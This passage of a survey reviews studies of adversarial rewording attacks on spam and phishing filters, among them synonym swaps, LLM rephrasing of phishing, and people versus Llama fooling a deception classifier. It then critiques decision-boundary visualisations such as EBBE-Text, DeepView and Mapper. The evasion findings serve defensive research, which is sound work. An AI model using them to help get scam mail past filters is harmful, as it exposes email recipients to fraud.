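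Deleting the deadline from an email changes its meaning, but automatic checks may miss this. The shorter email does not contradict the longer one, so it would pass a check for contradictions like that of Roth and colleagues. In a long email, the deletion might also barely lower the similarity between the two texts. A stricter check, which requires each text to follow from the other, would catch the deletion because the email with the deadline does not follow from the one without it.

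Stating the same deadline without the word "urgent" is a different kind of edit. It would pass the two-way check, since the reader learns the same facts and feels much the same pressure. The toy classifier would give both versions the same probability, 0.60. An experiment that counted them together would mix a true failure of the filter with a case in which the scammer had to weaken the message to get past it.

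How much rewording weakens a scam is uncertain. The comments that Francia and colleagues collected were almost evenly split over whether urgency made a phishing message more or less credible, so some readers might find a scam more convincing without a deadline. A sum of money can be harder to leave out, because a scam that promises a prize uses the money to attract victims.

Morris and colleagues point out that changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves a sentence's meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. Rewording can also change the meaning without changing the label, so an experiment on scam messages needs to define its label beforehand. Raters can then judge each reworded message without seeing the classifier's output, and answer separately whether it is still a scam, makes the same demands, and applies the same pressure.

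## What rewording does to spam and phishing classifiers

Most of the attack results so far come from film and business reviews. Researchers have run similar tests on spam and phishing filters, and some report sharp drops in accuracy. In several of these experiments, however, something besides the wording also changed between the two accuracy measurements.

### A fall from 99% to 64%

Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, combined six public collections into a corpus of 82,255 emails, 52% of them phishing. They trained two classifiers, a logistic regression on the emails' TF-IDF values and DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. They held back a fifth of the corpus for testing. They also used two test sets from an earlier research project, one of 5,000 computer-generated phishing emails and one of 275 emails that TextFooler and three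 similar programs had altered by replacing or misspelling words.

| Test emails | Measure | Logistic regression | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,451 held back from the corpus | Accuracy | 98.59% | 99.04% |
| 5,000 generated phishing emails | Share caught | 85.04% | 88.98% |
| 275 altered emails | Accuracy | 64.00% | 63.64% |
| of which 163 phishing | Share caught | 87.12% | 90.80% |
| of which 112 legitimate | Share let through | 30.36% | 24.11% |

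Both classifiers caught about nine in ten of the altered phishing emails, slightly more than they caught of the generated phishing emails, which no attack program had altered. Their accuracy was 64%, mostly because they flagged legitimate emails as phishing. The logistic regression flagged 78 legitimate emails and missed 21 phishing emails, while DistilBERT flagged 85 and missed 15. A filter that flagged every email in the altered set would have scored 59%.

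The high phishing detection rate is less surprising given that the test set dates from 2023, so the attack programs could not have tailored their edits to these two classifiers. Jin and colleagues found that film reviews reworded to fool one model mostly failed to fool others.

To illustrate the effect of false alarms, Ahmed and Pourmoafi imagine an organisation that receives 49,000 legitimate emails a day. At the rate in the table, the logistic regression would flag about 34,000 of them, but that rate is for emails altered by an attack program, which ordinary senders don't use. The same classifier flagged 1.6% of the unaltered legitimate test emails, which would mean about 770 false alarms a day.

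The altered words could have caused the false alarms, but the legitimate emails in the small set could also have differed from those in the training corpus before anyone altered them. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because the 275 emails are not altered versions of the 16,451, and the researchers did not score the original versions of the 275.

Ahmed and Pourmoafi also examined which words influenced the classifiers' decisions on altered emails. They used LIME, which removes words from a text and records how the output changes, and SHAP, which divides the output among the words. The two classifiers' top-ranked words did not overlap. The logistic regression relied on words such as "click", "account", "http" and "thanks", while DistilBERT relied on a wider range of names and words whose significance depended on context. They infer that the alterations damaged both kinds of evidence.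 An unfamiliar collection of emails could have the same effect, so this finding does not establish the cause either.

### How far accuracy falls without any rewording

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, measured the effect of changing only the email collection, without rewording the emails. They trained classifiers on phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and legitimate mail that Enron employees wrote between 1997 and mid-2001. Their best classifier, a small neural network, had an F1 score of 99.49% on test emails from the same periods. Its score fell to 84.39% on phishing emails from 2015 to 2024 and Enron mail from 2001 and 2002.

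Recall, the share of phishing caught, fell from 99.4% to 93.1%. The false positive rate, estimated from the published precision and recall, rose from about 0.1% to 5.5%, even though the legitimate mail came from the same company and was only slightly more recent.

Accuracy falls further when the source of the messages changes more. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained BERT on a mixture of Enron mail and spam. It correctly labelled 98.9% of new emails from that collection, 86.2% of emails from a mailing list for linguists, and 30.8% of text messages. It flagged 80% of the legitimate text messages as spam. A change of collection alone can therefore reduce accuracy as much as in the Hertfordshire study, with the same excess of false alarms.

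### Scoring the same emails twice

A paired comparison removes this ambiguity by scoring each email before and after rewording, so that only the wording differs. In a linear classifier, the text that the edit leaves unchanged cancels out of the difference between the two scores, including any date or company name that identifies which collection the email came from.

Counting the labels that change gives a simple test. Let b be the number of emails that the classifier labels correctly before rewording and wrongly afterwards, and c the number that change in the other direction. With n emails in total, accuracy falls by (b − c)/n. If rewording made no systematic difference, changes in the two directions would be about equally common. McNemar's test therefore calculates

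(b − c)² / (b + c)

and treats a value above about 3.8 as unlikely to be chance. Suppose that 60 of 275 emails change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 18 points and the test gives 36, which is strong evidence. If the counts were 12 and 8, the test would give 0.8, and the fall of 1.5 points could easily be chance.

Even with pairing, the style of the rewriting program can distort the results. The program may give all its output a similar style, and a filter may associate that style with legitimate mail. Every rewritten phishing email would then look safer to the filter, even if the program had done nothing to disguise the scam. Researchers can detect this by also rewriting legitimate emails and by comparing deliberate attacks with ordinary paraphrases.

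### Changing single words in spam

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained six neural networks on Enron mail and spam, then scored the same 6,744 emails before and after changing 3% of the words. To choose which words to change, they used one of the six, a recurrent network, to score how spam-like each word was on its own. They replaced the chosen words with synonyms, deleted them, or substituted a marker for "unknown word".

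| Filter | Unaltered | Synonyms | Words deleted | Unknown-word marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 98.6% | 96.3% | 65.4% | 55.4% |
| Recurrent network with attention | 99.1% | 97.4% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 97.1% | 77.6% | 88.8% |
| Fully connected network | 98.4% | 96.8% | 79.6% | 81.1% |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 97.2% | 96.6% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
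| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 93.8% | 81.3% | 55.4% |

Replacing words with synonyms, the only one of these edits meant to keep the meaning, lowered performance by 0.6 to 3.5 points. This understates the effect synonyms could have, because many of the selected words had none and stayed unchanged. Deleting words lowered performance far more, but a spam email without the words that make its offer may no longer look like spam to a reader either.

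The ranking of the filters also depends on how the attacked words are chosen. The recurrent network supplied the word scores, so the attack suited it best, and it lost the most accuracy when the researchers deleted words chosen by those scores. Deleting words chosen by two other methods lowered its accuracy by only about 2 points.

In a separate test, Hotoğlu and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 to write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. DistilBERT labelled 71% of them correctly, while the other five filters labelled between 32% and 46% correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Because these emails were new rather than reworded, the result is another case of filters failing on an unfamiliar collection.

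Like Lowd and Meek twenty years earlier, Tang and Li added words to spam instead of replacing them. For the Enron collection, they used eleven words that appeared only in legitimate mail and strongly influenced a simpler classifier. Most were names from the company's own correspondence, so they were more typical of Enron's mail than of legitimate mail in general. The table gives the share of spam that GPT-2 and BERT missed, as a range across both models after one and two rounds of training.

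| Position of the added words | Spam missed |
|---|---|
| None added | 0.9–3.5% |
| Start of the email | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 27–38% |
| After the third sentence | 5–13% |
| End of the email | 1.5–5.4% |

The 100% failure rate probably arises because both classifiers read only the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of each email. Eleven unusual names can take up most of that space, leaving little or no spam to judge, and words at the end of a long email cannot affect the result at all. Tang and Li instead attribute the pattern to the way language models use earlier context to interpret later text, but the token limit is a simpler explanation. A filter that reads whole emails could behave quite differently.

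### Rephrasing whole emails

Language models can rewrite an entire email at once. In an early test, Afane, Wei and colleagues (*Next-Generation Phishing*, 2024) used GPT-4o to rephrase phishing emails from two public collections. They compared three mail filters (Gmail's, Proofpoint's and the open-source SpamAssassin), three classical models trained on 1,500 emails, and five language models. The figures below average the results over both collections and two styles of rephrasing.

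| Detectors in 2024 | Accuracy on original emails | Accuracy after rephrasing | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filters | 96.6% | 91.2% | 5.3 points |
| Classical models | 94.5% | 87.4% | 7.1 points |
| Language models | 97.4% | 92.1% | 5.3 points |

Only the phishing emails were reworded, and they made up half of each collection, so the share of phishing caught fell by 11 to 14 points, about twice the drop in accuracy. The classical models lost the most, but that may be due as much to their small training set as to their design. These systems all date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the filters that providers run today.

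Afane and colleagues also trained the classical models on a set that included rephrased emails. Accuracy on rephrased phishing rose by 10.9 points for logistic regression, 10.4 for naive Bayes and 12.9 for a support vector machine. The test set contained only phishing emails, so it could not show whether false alarms increased, and a model that had become more likely to flag any email would also have improved. The same kind of program generated both the training and test emails, so the models may have learned its style.

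The effect of rephrasing depends on whether a person or a language model does it. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten phishing detectors without retraining them and scored each by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when all labels are correct and about 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on mail written by language models than on mail written by people. The best, SecureNet, scored 0.78 on mail written by people and 0.53 on mail written by language models.

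In one part of the benchmark, six language models wrote phishing emails using the same procedure. SecureNet scored 0.64 when Llama wrote the emails and 0.19 when Claude did. In another part, the researchers compared ways of rewriting emails. SecureNet scored 0.74 on one rewritten set and 0.46 on another, while SpamAssassin scored 0.23 and 0.42 on the same two sets. The set that was harder for one detector was easier for the other, so a loss measured with one rewriting program and one detector does not generalise far.

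Chen and colleagues looked for a reason in the emails' persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and scored 21 pairs of them. All 21 pairs scored higher in phishing than in legitimate mail when people wrote the emails, but only two did, by small margins, when language models wrote them. Language models made the phishing more persuasive, but for most pairs they raised the scores of legitimate mail even more. Persuasive wording then becomes weaker evidence of phishing, even if scammers don't try to avoid it.

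### Seven versions of every email

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2026) extends the paired design from two versions of an email to seven. Its PhishFuzzer collection, built at the University of Oslo, starts from 3,300 real phishing, spam and legitimate emails. A language model wrote six variants of each email with the same purpose, one for each combination of three lengths and a well-known or invented organisation. The collection has 23,100 emails in total.

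Two language models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, classified the emails from their subject and body without task-specific training. Rewording lowered Qwen's accuracy, but Gemini's stayed the same or rose by up to 2 points.

| Result | Qwen-2.5-72B | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all emails | 68.8% | 73.3% |
| Families with all seven versions right | 52.9% | 60.5% |
| Families with all seven versions wrong | 15.5% | 14.2% |
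| Families with some right and some wrong | 31.7% | 25.3% |

Qwen labelled all seven versions correctly in 53% of families. If it had a 68.8% chance of labelling each version correctly, independently of the others, it would have done so in only 7%. Its errors are therefore concentrated in certain emails, whatever their wording. The bottom row is the better guide to sensitivity to rewording, because in those families the label depended on the version.

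Some of those label changes have causes other than wording. The shortest variants have 4 to 8 sentences and the longest 25 to 40, so an email could gain or lose a good deal of evidence, and some variants name a different organisation. Qwen may also have been less accurate on the variants partly because it recognised some of the original emails from its training data. Rewording those emails would lower its accuracy even if it were not sensitive to wording. Qwen did markedly worse on emails from private inboxes than on emails from public collections, which Toth and colleagues take as a sign that the public emails were in its training data.

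If an original email is mislabeled, all six of its variants are too. One email labeled as phishing was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Gemini's classification of every version differed from the label, and Gemini was right that the email was not phishing. The team corrected the label in the published dataset.

### Why the line between spam and legitimate mail is weak

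Most of the errors on PhishFuzzer were of one kind. Qwen labelled 5,419 spam emails as legitimate, which is three quarters of all its mistakes, and Gemini did the same with 4,930, or four fifths. Both models caught fewer than three in ten spam emails. They separated phishing from legitimate mail much better, although they made different errors there:

| Error | Qwen-2.5-72B | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
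| Spam labelled legitimate | 5,419 | 4,930 |
| Phishing labelled legitimate | 1,190 | 33 |
| Legitimate mail labelled phishing | 29 | 398 |

A phishing email misrepresents who sent it, and its text or links often reveal this, but spam may be entirely truthful. Whether a conference invitation is spam depends on whether the recipient wants it, so two people could reasonably label the same invitation differently. A classifier that sees only the text cannot tell whether the recipient wants the email, and these two models usually labeled such emails "legitimate".

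Adding the sender's address, links and attachment names made this worse. Qwen's share of spam caught fell from 25.1% to 19.1%, and Gemini's from 28.7% to 24.7%. A real company's address makes an advertisement look like legitimate mail. The same information improved phishing detection, partly because the rules for generating the emails required deceptive web domains in phishing variants that impersonated well-known organisations and allowed real domains in the other two classes.

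An experiment that groups phishing and spam under one positive label has the same weakness. If a reworded message moves from "spam" to "legitimate", the filter may have failed, or the original label may have been subjective. Results on phishing alone are easier to interpret.

### People and a language model as attackers

In the experiments so far, programs did the rewording. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, had both people and a language model reword stories to fool a classifier. The classifier judged whether a short personal story was true or invented, and was right 78% of the time. They chose 262 stories that it had labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. The attackers had to reverse the label while keeping the story's meaning, natural style and approximate length.

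Each of 330 online participants worked on one story and could try up to ten times, seeing the classifier's label and probability after every attempt. The language model Llama 3.3 made the same number of attacks under the same rules. After exclusions, 223 attacks by people and 278 by the model remained.

| Goal | Success, people | Success, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
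| Make a true story look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

To make an invented story look true, people used fewer words about thinking and more about sights, sounds and other perceptions. They did the reverse to make a true story look invented. Llama made larger changes, but always in the direction the classifier associated with truth, regardless of the goal.

The researchers then asked Llama to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning lies or a classifier. One paraphrase made 35.4% of the invented stories look true, compared with 53.8% for Llama's first deliberate attempt to deceive. Paraphrasing with no instruction to deceive was therefore about two thirds as successful.

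Llama's style is a more likely explanation for most of the fall than regression to the mean. Texts selected for very high scores tend to score a little lower after any change, because some of the original score was luck, and this could explain part of the effect. But the true stories had passed the same cut-off, and a plain paraphrase lowered their probability of the correct label by an average of only 1 point, compared with 32 points for the invented ones.

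If a mail filter treats a language model's style as a sign of legitimate mail, a scammer who uses a language model only to correct grammar could also benefit. Afane and colleagues rephrased only the phishing half of their emails, so this effect may account for some of the fall they measured. Rephrasing the legitimate half too would have tested this.

The experiment is limited evidence about email because it used one classifier and personal stories, and the attackers saw exact probabilities, which a mail filter does not normally reveal. Lost details could also go unnoticed, because other participants checked each version's meaning only by judging whether it followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the story. Based on these ratings, the researchers excluded the 70 least faithful human versions and none of Llama's.

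### What the samples say about model families

Neither of the Hertfordshire classifiers was measurably more robust than the other. They disagreed on 49 of the 275 altered emails. DistilBERT alone was wrong on 25 of them, and the logistic regression alone on 24. A significant difference under McNemar's test would have required a split of about 17 to 32, a gap of 15 emails or 5.5 points. This test set is too small to establish a narrower gap.

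Other comparisons rest on more emails:

| Comparison | Difference | Sample | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT and logistic regression on altered emails | 0.4 points | 275 emails | No |
| DistilBERT and logistic regression on generated phishing | 3.9 points | 5,000 emails | Yes |
| Accuracy lost to synonyms, DistilBERT and the transformer trained from scratch | 3.5 and 0.6 points | 6,744 emails | Yes |
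| Gemini and Qwen, families with all seven versions right | 7.7 points | 3,300 families | Yes |
| Gemini on private emails, originals and variants | At most 2 points | 300 originals | No |

The precision of the PhishFuzzer comparisons depends more on the number of email families than on the number of emails, because seven versions of one message are not seven independent tests. For the 300 private originals, chance alone could shift Gemini's measured accuracy by about 5 points in either direction.

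DistilBERT handled unfamiliar emails better than its rivals. It caught more of the generated phishing in the Hertfordshire study and labelled 71% of the GPT-3.5 emails correctly, while no other filter passed 46%. It had learned from a large body of general text before its training on email, which plausibly helped with new kinds of writing. It had no such advantage when attack programs changed individual words. It did no better than the logistic regression in the Hertfordshire study, and it lost the most accuracy of the six filters that Hotoğlu and colleagues tested when synonyms replaced words.

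These calculations account only for chance in which emails were chosen. A neural network retrained from a different random starting point can behave differently, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi trained each classifier once. Because of limited hardware, they also trained DistilBERT on only 50,000 of the 65,804 training emails. Even the differences marked "yes" are therefore between particular trained models, and showing that one family is more robust than another would take several training runs of each.

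## Ways of drawing the boundary, and how they mislead

A count of changed labels doesn't show how close each message came to changing label. Researchers draw pictures to show this, but a classifier uses hundreds or thousands of numbers per message and a page has only two dimensions, so every picture drops most of the information. The simplest pictures drop the most, but a reader can check everything they show.

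### Curves

One kind of curve plots the probability of phishing against the number of cues in a message. The toy classifier's three phishing cues can combine in eight ways:

| Number of cues | Which cues | Probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | "click"; "urgent"; money amount | 0.25; 0.29; 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 2 | "urgent" and "click"; money and "click"; money and "urgent" | 0.50; 0.60; 0.65 | 0.58 |
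| 3 | All | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The average crosses a threshold of 0.5 between one cue and two, so the curve wrongly suggests that the filter flags any message with two cues. A message with "urgent" and "click" lies exactly on the boundary, and the filter lets it through.

Averaging can also hide sudden jumps. Suppose a neural classifier's probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at the first cue in one message, the second in another and the third in another. The averages for zero to three cues are 0.10, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.90, a steady rise that occurs in none of the three messages. Drawing one thin line per message makes the jumps visible.

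The vertical axis also changes the shape of the plot. As a writer repeats "urgent" in the toy message, the logit rises in a straight line, while the probability flattens near the top because of the sigmoid.

The messages have to be edited copies of one another, as in any paired comparison. Otherwise the curve also reflects differences in length and subject.

Another kind of curve tracks a classifier's probability for a single text through successive rewordings. A curve for the dinosaur-film review that Meng and Wattenhofer attacked would have four dots, one for the original and one for each replacement. Only the dots represent real texts, not the lines between them. The probability falls partly because the attack keeps only the synonyms that lower it. A fair plot would add a line for randomly chosen synonyms and show human ratings of how well the meaning is preserved at each step.

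### An exact slice of the toy classifier

A plot with two cues as its axes can show the boundary itself. Let u be the number of times "urgent" occurs and m the number of money amounts, and keep the other words fixed, with one "click" and no "meeting". The logit is then −2.0 + 0.9 + 1.1u + 1.5m. With a threshold of 0.5, the boundary is where this equals 0:

1.1u + 1.5m = 1.1

The boundary is a straight line that crosses the "urgent" axis at 1 and the money axis at 0.73. Only the whole-number points on the plot represent possible messages, but the line is exact.

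The drawback is that the line depends on the words that are not on the axes:

| Fixed conditions | Boundary | Crosses the "urgent" axis at | Crosses the money axis at |
|---|---|---|---|
| "click", threshold 0.5 | 1.1u + 1.5m = 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Neither "click" nor "meeting", threshold 0.5 | 1.1u + 1.5m = 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| "click" and "meeting", threshold 0.5 | 1.1u + 1.5m = 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
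| "click", threshold 0.9 | 1.1u + 1.5m = 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The four lines are parallel. The first three are different slices through the same boundary, and only the fourth, which uses the new threshold, shows the boundary in a new position. Someone who saw the lines one after another might conclude that the boundary had moved three times. If retraining changed the weight of "urgent", the line would tilt.

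A researcher can make the same plot for a neural classifier by writing and scoring a message for each whole-number point. This gives a grid of exact scores for real texts, but any line through the grid is a guess because the effect of each word depends on the others.

### EBBE-Text and the distance to the plane

A neural classifier's embeddings have no entry for "urgent" that could serve as an axis. They do have an exact distance to the boundary plane, and EBBE-Text, the tool that Delaforge and colleagues built, arranges its picture around it. The tool starts by finding the point on the plane closest to each text's embedding h:

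u = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Subtracting a multiple of the weights w moves the embedding straight towards the plane, and the fraction is the multiple that makes w·u equal to 0.

The formula leaves out the bias b, so it is exact only if the plane passes through the origin. Otherwise the numerator should be w·h + b. The toy classifier shows the difference if its four counts are treated as an embedding. For the message with three phishing cues, the full formula gives a boundary point with counts of 0.76 for "urgent" and 0.67 for money amounts. Without the bias, the formula gives 0.44 and 0.23, where the logit is −2.0 instead of 0. The distances in the picture would still be right, because the tool takes them from the classifier's output, but the error could affect which texts appear next to each other.

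EBBE-Text then draws the picture in four steps:

1. It links every text and every projected point to its nearest neighbours, four by default.
2. It deletes weak links until the network breaks into groups of at most about 800 points, which Delaforge and colleagues call localities.
3. Within a locality, it stacks the projected points in a vertical line and keeps linked points close together. This line is the boundary.
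4. It places each real text to the left or right of the line according to the predicted class. The horizontal distance reflects the classifier's certainty, and the height is the median height of the text's neighbours.

Each dot's colour shows its true label, so a dot on the wrong side of the line for its colour is an error. The horizontal positions are reliable, but each vertical position is a compromise between neighbouring dots. The line is straight because the program draws it that way, so its straightness is not a finding.

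A user can also select a text, follow its neighbours towards the boundary, and type in an edited version to see its position. In one example, a mostly favourable Amazon review ended by saying that the product had not arrived, and the network classified it as negative. When the researchers deleted the ending, the prediction became positive.

In another case study, a version of GPT-2 sorted 8,972 news headlines into real and fake. It labelled 702 real headlines as fake but only 2 fake ones as real. The errors lay within about 4 units of the boundary, while groups without errors rarely came closer than 6. Delaforge and colleagues conclude that the boundary should be nearer to the fake side. Moving the threshold might therefore correct many of the errors without retraining.

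To test whether people could read the picture, the team asked 21 master's students 23 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The students did best on questions about localities (90% correct) and about the boundary and distances to it (85%), and worst when they had to find a text in other two-dimensional views (64%). All the results were far above the 25% expected from guessing. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the drawing gave people a more accurate idea of the network.

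The tool handles only two classes, and Delaforge and colleagues advise against using it for more than 100,000 texts. It is least informative about networks that separate the classes well, because many localities then contain texts from only one side of the boundary.

### Colouring the space between texts

A decision boundary map colours all the space between texts, which EBBE-Text leaves blank. A program first reduces each item's list of numbers to two coordinates, usually with t-SNE or UMAP, which try to keep neighbouring items close together. It then uses an inverse projection, a function that turns any position on the page back into a full list of numbers. Finally, it feeds the list for each pixel to the classifier and colours the pixel by the predicted class.

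Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2021), in *UnProjection*, trained a neural network to do the reverse step, reproducing each known item's original numbers from its two map coordinates. Between known items, the network interpolates. On a map of handwritten digits, moving the mouse from a 0 to a 6 produced plausible images in between. The same procedure on emails would produce averages of embeddings, and most pixels would not correspond to any sentence that a person could write.

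Ordinary distances can be a poor basis for the layout. Two photographs may be close because both are dark, although the classifier labels them differently. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, include the classifier's output in the distance. They take a straight path from item x to item y, divide it into n steps with points p₀ to pₙ, and add up

d(x, y) = the sum over all steps of (1 − λ) · J(f(pᵢ₋₁), f(pᵢ)) + λ · D(pᵢ₋₁, pᵢ)

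Here f gives the classifier's probabilities, J measures how much they change during a step, and D is the ordinary distance. The setting λ, from 0 to 1, determines how much D counts. If the path leaves the "phishing" region and comes back, both crossings add to the total, so two phishing emails with legitimate mail between them end up far apart.

Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on 300 small photographs and a network that classified 91.7% of such images correctly. An image's nearest neighbours correctly predicted the network's label for only 18.3% of images in a layout based on ordinary distances, compared with 96.3% in the DeepView layout. The background colour matched the network's label for 99.5% of the images used to build the map and 83.3% of those held back. The second figure is a better guide to how well the colours match the network's labels in the gaps between dots, but it comes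 from only about 90 images.

Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs*, applied DeepView to BERT. In their plots, each dot is a sentence's embedding, and the background consists of calculated embeddings. They compared an unchanged encoder, with only a new classifier on top, to encoders also trained for the task. The numbers are averages over several language tasks, with 250 texts from each.

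| Encoder | Weight of the classifier's output in the distance | Neighbours indicate a different label | Background has a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 0 | 27% | 31% |
| Left as it was | 0.2 | 2% | 3% |
| Trained for the task | 0 | 2% | 1% |

For the trained encoder, the ordinary distance was enough to produce neat regions, because training had already arranged the embeddings by label. For the untrained encoder, neat regions appeared only when the distance included the classifier's output. Neat regions in a DeepView map are therefore weak evidence that the classes are separate in the embedding space.

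They are also weak evidence that the classifier is right, because the comparison uses its predictions instead of the true labels. On one task, the classifier on the untrained encoder was right only 47% of the time, yet the background still matched its predictions for 88% of the texts.

Roberts and colleagues also hid one attacked sentence, a negative film review with a random web link at the end, among 5,000 others. They looked in the palest part of the map, where the classifier was least certain, and the fifth sentence they opened was the attacked one. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and they knew there was something to find. A list of the texts with the smallest margins might have led them to it as quickly as the map did.

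### One surface through a large space

A page has two coordinates, so a smooth inverse projection can reach only a surface in the original space. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, showed this in three dimensions by training six kinds of classifier on three measurements of 100 iris flowers from two species. They drew each classifier's true boundary together with the surfaces from three mapping methods, including DeepView. Each surface cut through the true boundary, and the boundary line on the map was where the two met.

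The maps did capture general features, such as whether a boundary was smooth or jagged. But the decision tree's region for one species had two separate pieces, and only one of the three maps showed both. Wang and Telea then measured how many dimensions the surfaces had when the data had many more than three, and always found two.

For a typical BERT classifier, the boundary is a 767-dimensional plane in a 768-dimensional embedding space, and a map shows only a thin curve from it. The map therefore has the same weakness as the two-cue slice of the toy classifier, and its surface is also curved, with axes that have no meaning. A curved surface can meet a flat plane in a winding line or in several closed loops, so an "island" of phishing on a map may come from the curve of the surface even though the boundary has no islands.

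Changing the method does not remove the limit. *Investigating desirable properties of inverse projections* reports that smoother surfaces fit the data points less well, and *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* found no method that was best in every respect. In *LCIP*, Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) let the user pull the surface towards a chosen item to explore more of the space. They tested this on images, where a person can see at once whether a calculated item makes sense.

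### A bad map of a good classifier

In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) try to get better maps by arranging the items according to their Shapley values, which divide a classifier's output among the input features. Two photographs of the digit 2 in different colours may lie close together if the same strokes led to the prediction. The inverse projection still leads back to the original images, so the map's colours come from the same classifier as before.

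They measured how often an image landed on a pixel with the label that the classifier had given it:

| Images | Classifier's accuracy | Agreement, ordinary map | Agreement, Shapley map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| Photographed digits (SVHN) | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships (CIFAR-4) | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

On the photographed digits, the ordinary map was a scatter of tiny fragments, which would have made a classifier with 95.3% accuracy look broken. The Shapley map was much better there but slightly worse on the other two collections. It also took about 21 hours of computing for the photographed digits.

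The better map showed that the regions for 3 and 7 were each split into separate pieces, because the network treated light digits on a dark background differently from dark digits on a light one. When Watkin and colleagues removed the brightness from those two classes and retrained the network, accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

All these figures come from images. The measure also counts only pixels that contain a real item, so it doesn't provide evidence about the colours in between. Watkin and colleagues noticed that the Shapley map's calculated images often looked little like the originals, and argued that this is an advantage because the map explores more of the classifier's behaviour. That argument is weaker for a mail filter, which only receives real messages.

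### Graphs of neighbouring texts

Mapper, a method from topology (the study of how shapes connect), avoids calculated points. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tweets that RoBERTa, a language model, had learned to classify as offensive or not. Mapper reduces each tweet's embedding to one number, such as its position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most, and divides the range of that number into 40 overlapping intervals. Within each interval, it groups tweets whose full embeddings are close, and each group becomes a node in a graph. Because the intervals overlap, two nodes can share a tweet, and Mapper draws a line between nodes that do. A node's position on the page is arbitrary, so only the lines show how the groups are related.

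UMAP showed the offensive tweets as one compact cluster, while Mapper showed several separate regions. Five people had labelled each tweet, so Rair and colleagues could compare clear cases with disputed ones. The table shows how many connected regions were at least 90% uniform, first by the model's predictions and then by the majority label.

| Agreement among the five people | Uniform by prediction | Uniform by majority label |
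|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 99.5% | 81.8% |
| Four agreed | 98.0% | 54.8% |
| Three agreed | 98.0% | 31.5% |

The model gave nearly every region a single label, even where people split three to two. This uniformity is less surprising than it looks, because the model computes its predictions from the same embeddings that the graph groups together. A model might also give uniform labels to messages that people disagree about classifying as spam, and the graph would then hide how subjective those labels are.

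The number of regions depends on the settings. The graphs broke into many fragments with more than 50 intervals and lost detail with fewer than 30. Rair and colleagues recommend comparing graphs made with the same settings and not treating any one graph as the true shape.

### A picture of a different task

*Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Nguyen and Grover, 2024) maps the decision boundaries of language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. The examples were labelled pairs of numbers, and the model had to label 2,500 more pairs on a grid. The resulting regions were ragged and fragmented, even for tasks where a straight line could separate the classes and even when accuracy was high. Shuffling the same 32 examples changed the boundary.

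Zhao and colleagues then made similar pictures for six text tasks, including sentiment and hate speech, and the boundaries were again ragged. They reduced each text's embedding to two coordinates with t-SNE and put those two numbers in the prompt instead of the text. The pictures therefore show how the model classifies pairs of numbers, and are weak evidence of how it would classify the sentences. The researchers acknowledge that the reduction adds confounding factors.

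### Checking a plot that seems to show a shift

Suppose that two plots, one from before a change and one from after, show phishing emails on different sides of a line. The texts may have moved, the boundary may have moved, or the researchers may have refitted the projection. Five checks help to tell these apart:

1. Did the texts move? Make a paired comparison of the logits before and after rewording. The plot should join each message to its own reworded version, because two clouds of dots can look alike even if many messages have swapped sides.
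2. Did the boundary move? Score a set of unedited messages with the old and new classifiers and compare the labels. For a language model that learns from examples in its prompt, the examples and their order are part of the classifier. If the texts and the classifier both changed, score both versions of every message with both classifiers.
3. Did the researchers refit the projection? Unedited messages should stay in the same place on the page. With t-SNE, adding the reworded emails can move every dot, because the method lays out all the points together. DeepView's layout depends on the classifier, so retraining the classifier moves the dots too. Some other maps lay out the data without using the classifier, which allows two classifiers to share one layout.
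4. Are the hidden conditions the same? In a slice, the words that are not on the axes must have the same counts in both plots. In a Mapper graph, the number of intervals and the overlap must match.
5. How often is the map right? Look for the share of held-back texts whose background colour matches the classifier's label. If the map is wrong for one text in six, it cannot support a claim that rewording moved one text in twenty.

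## Finding which words drove a decision

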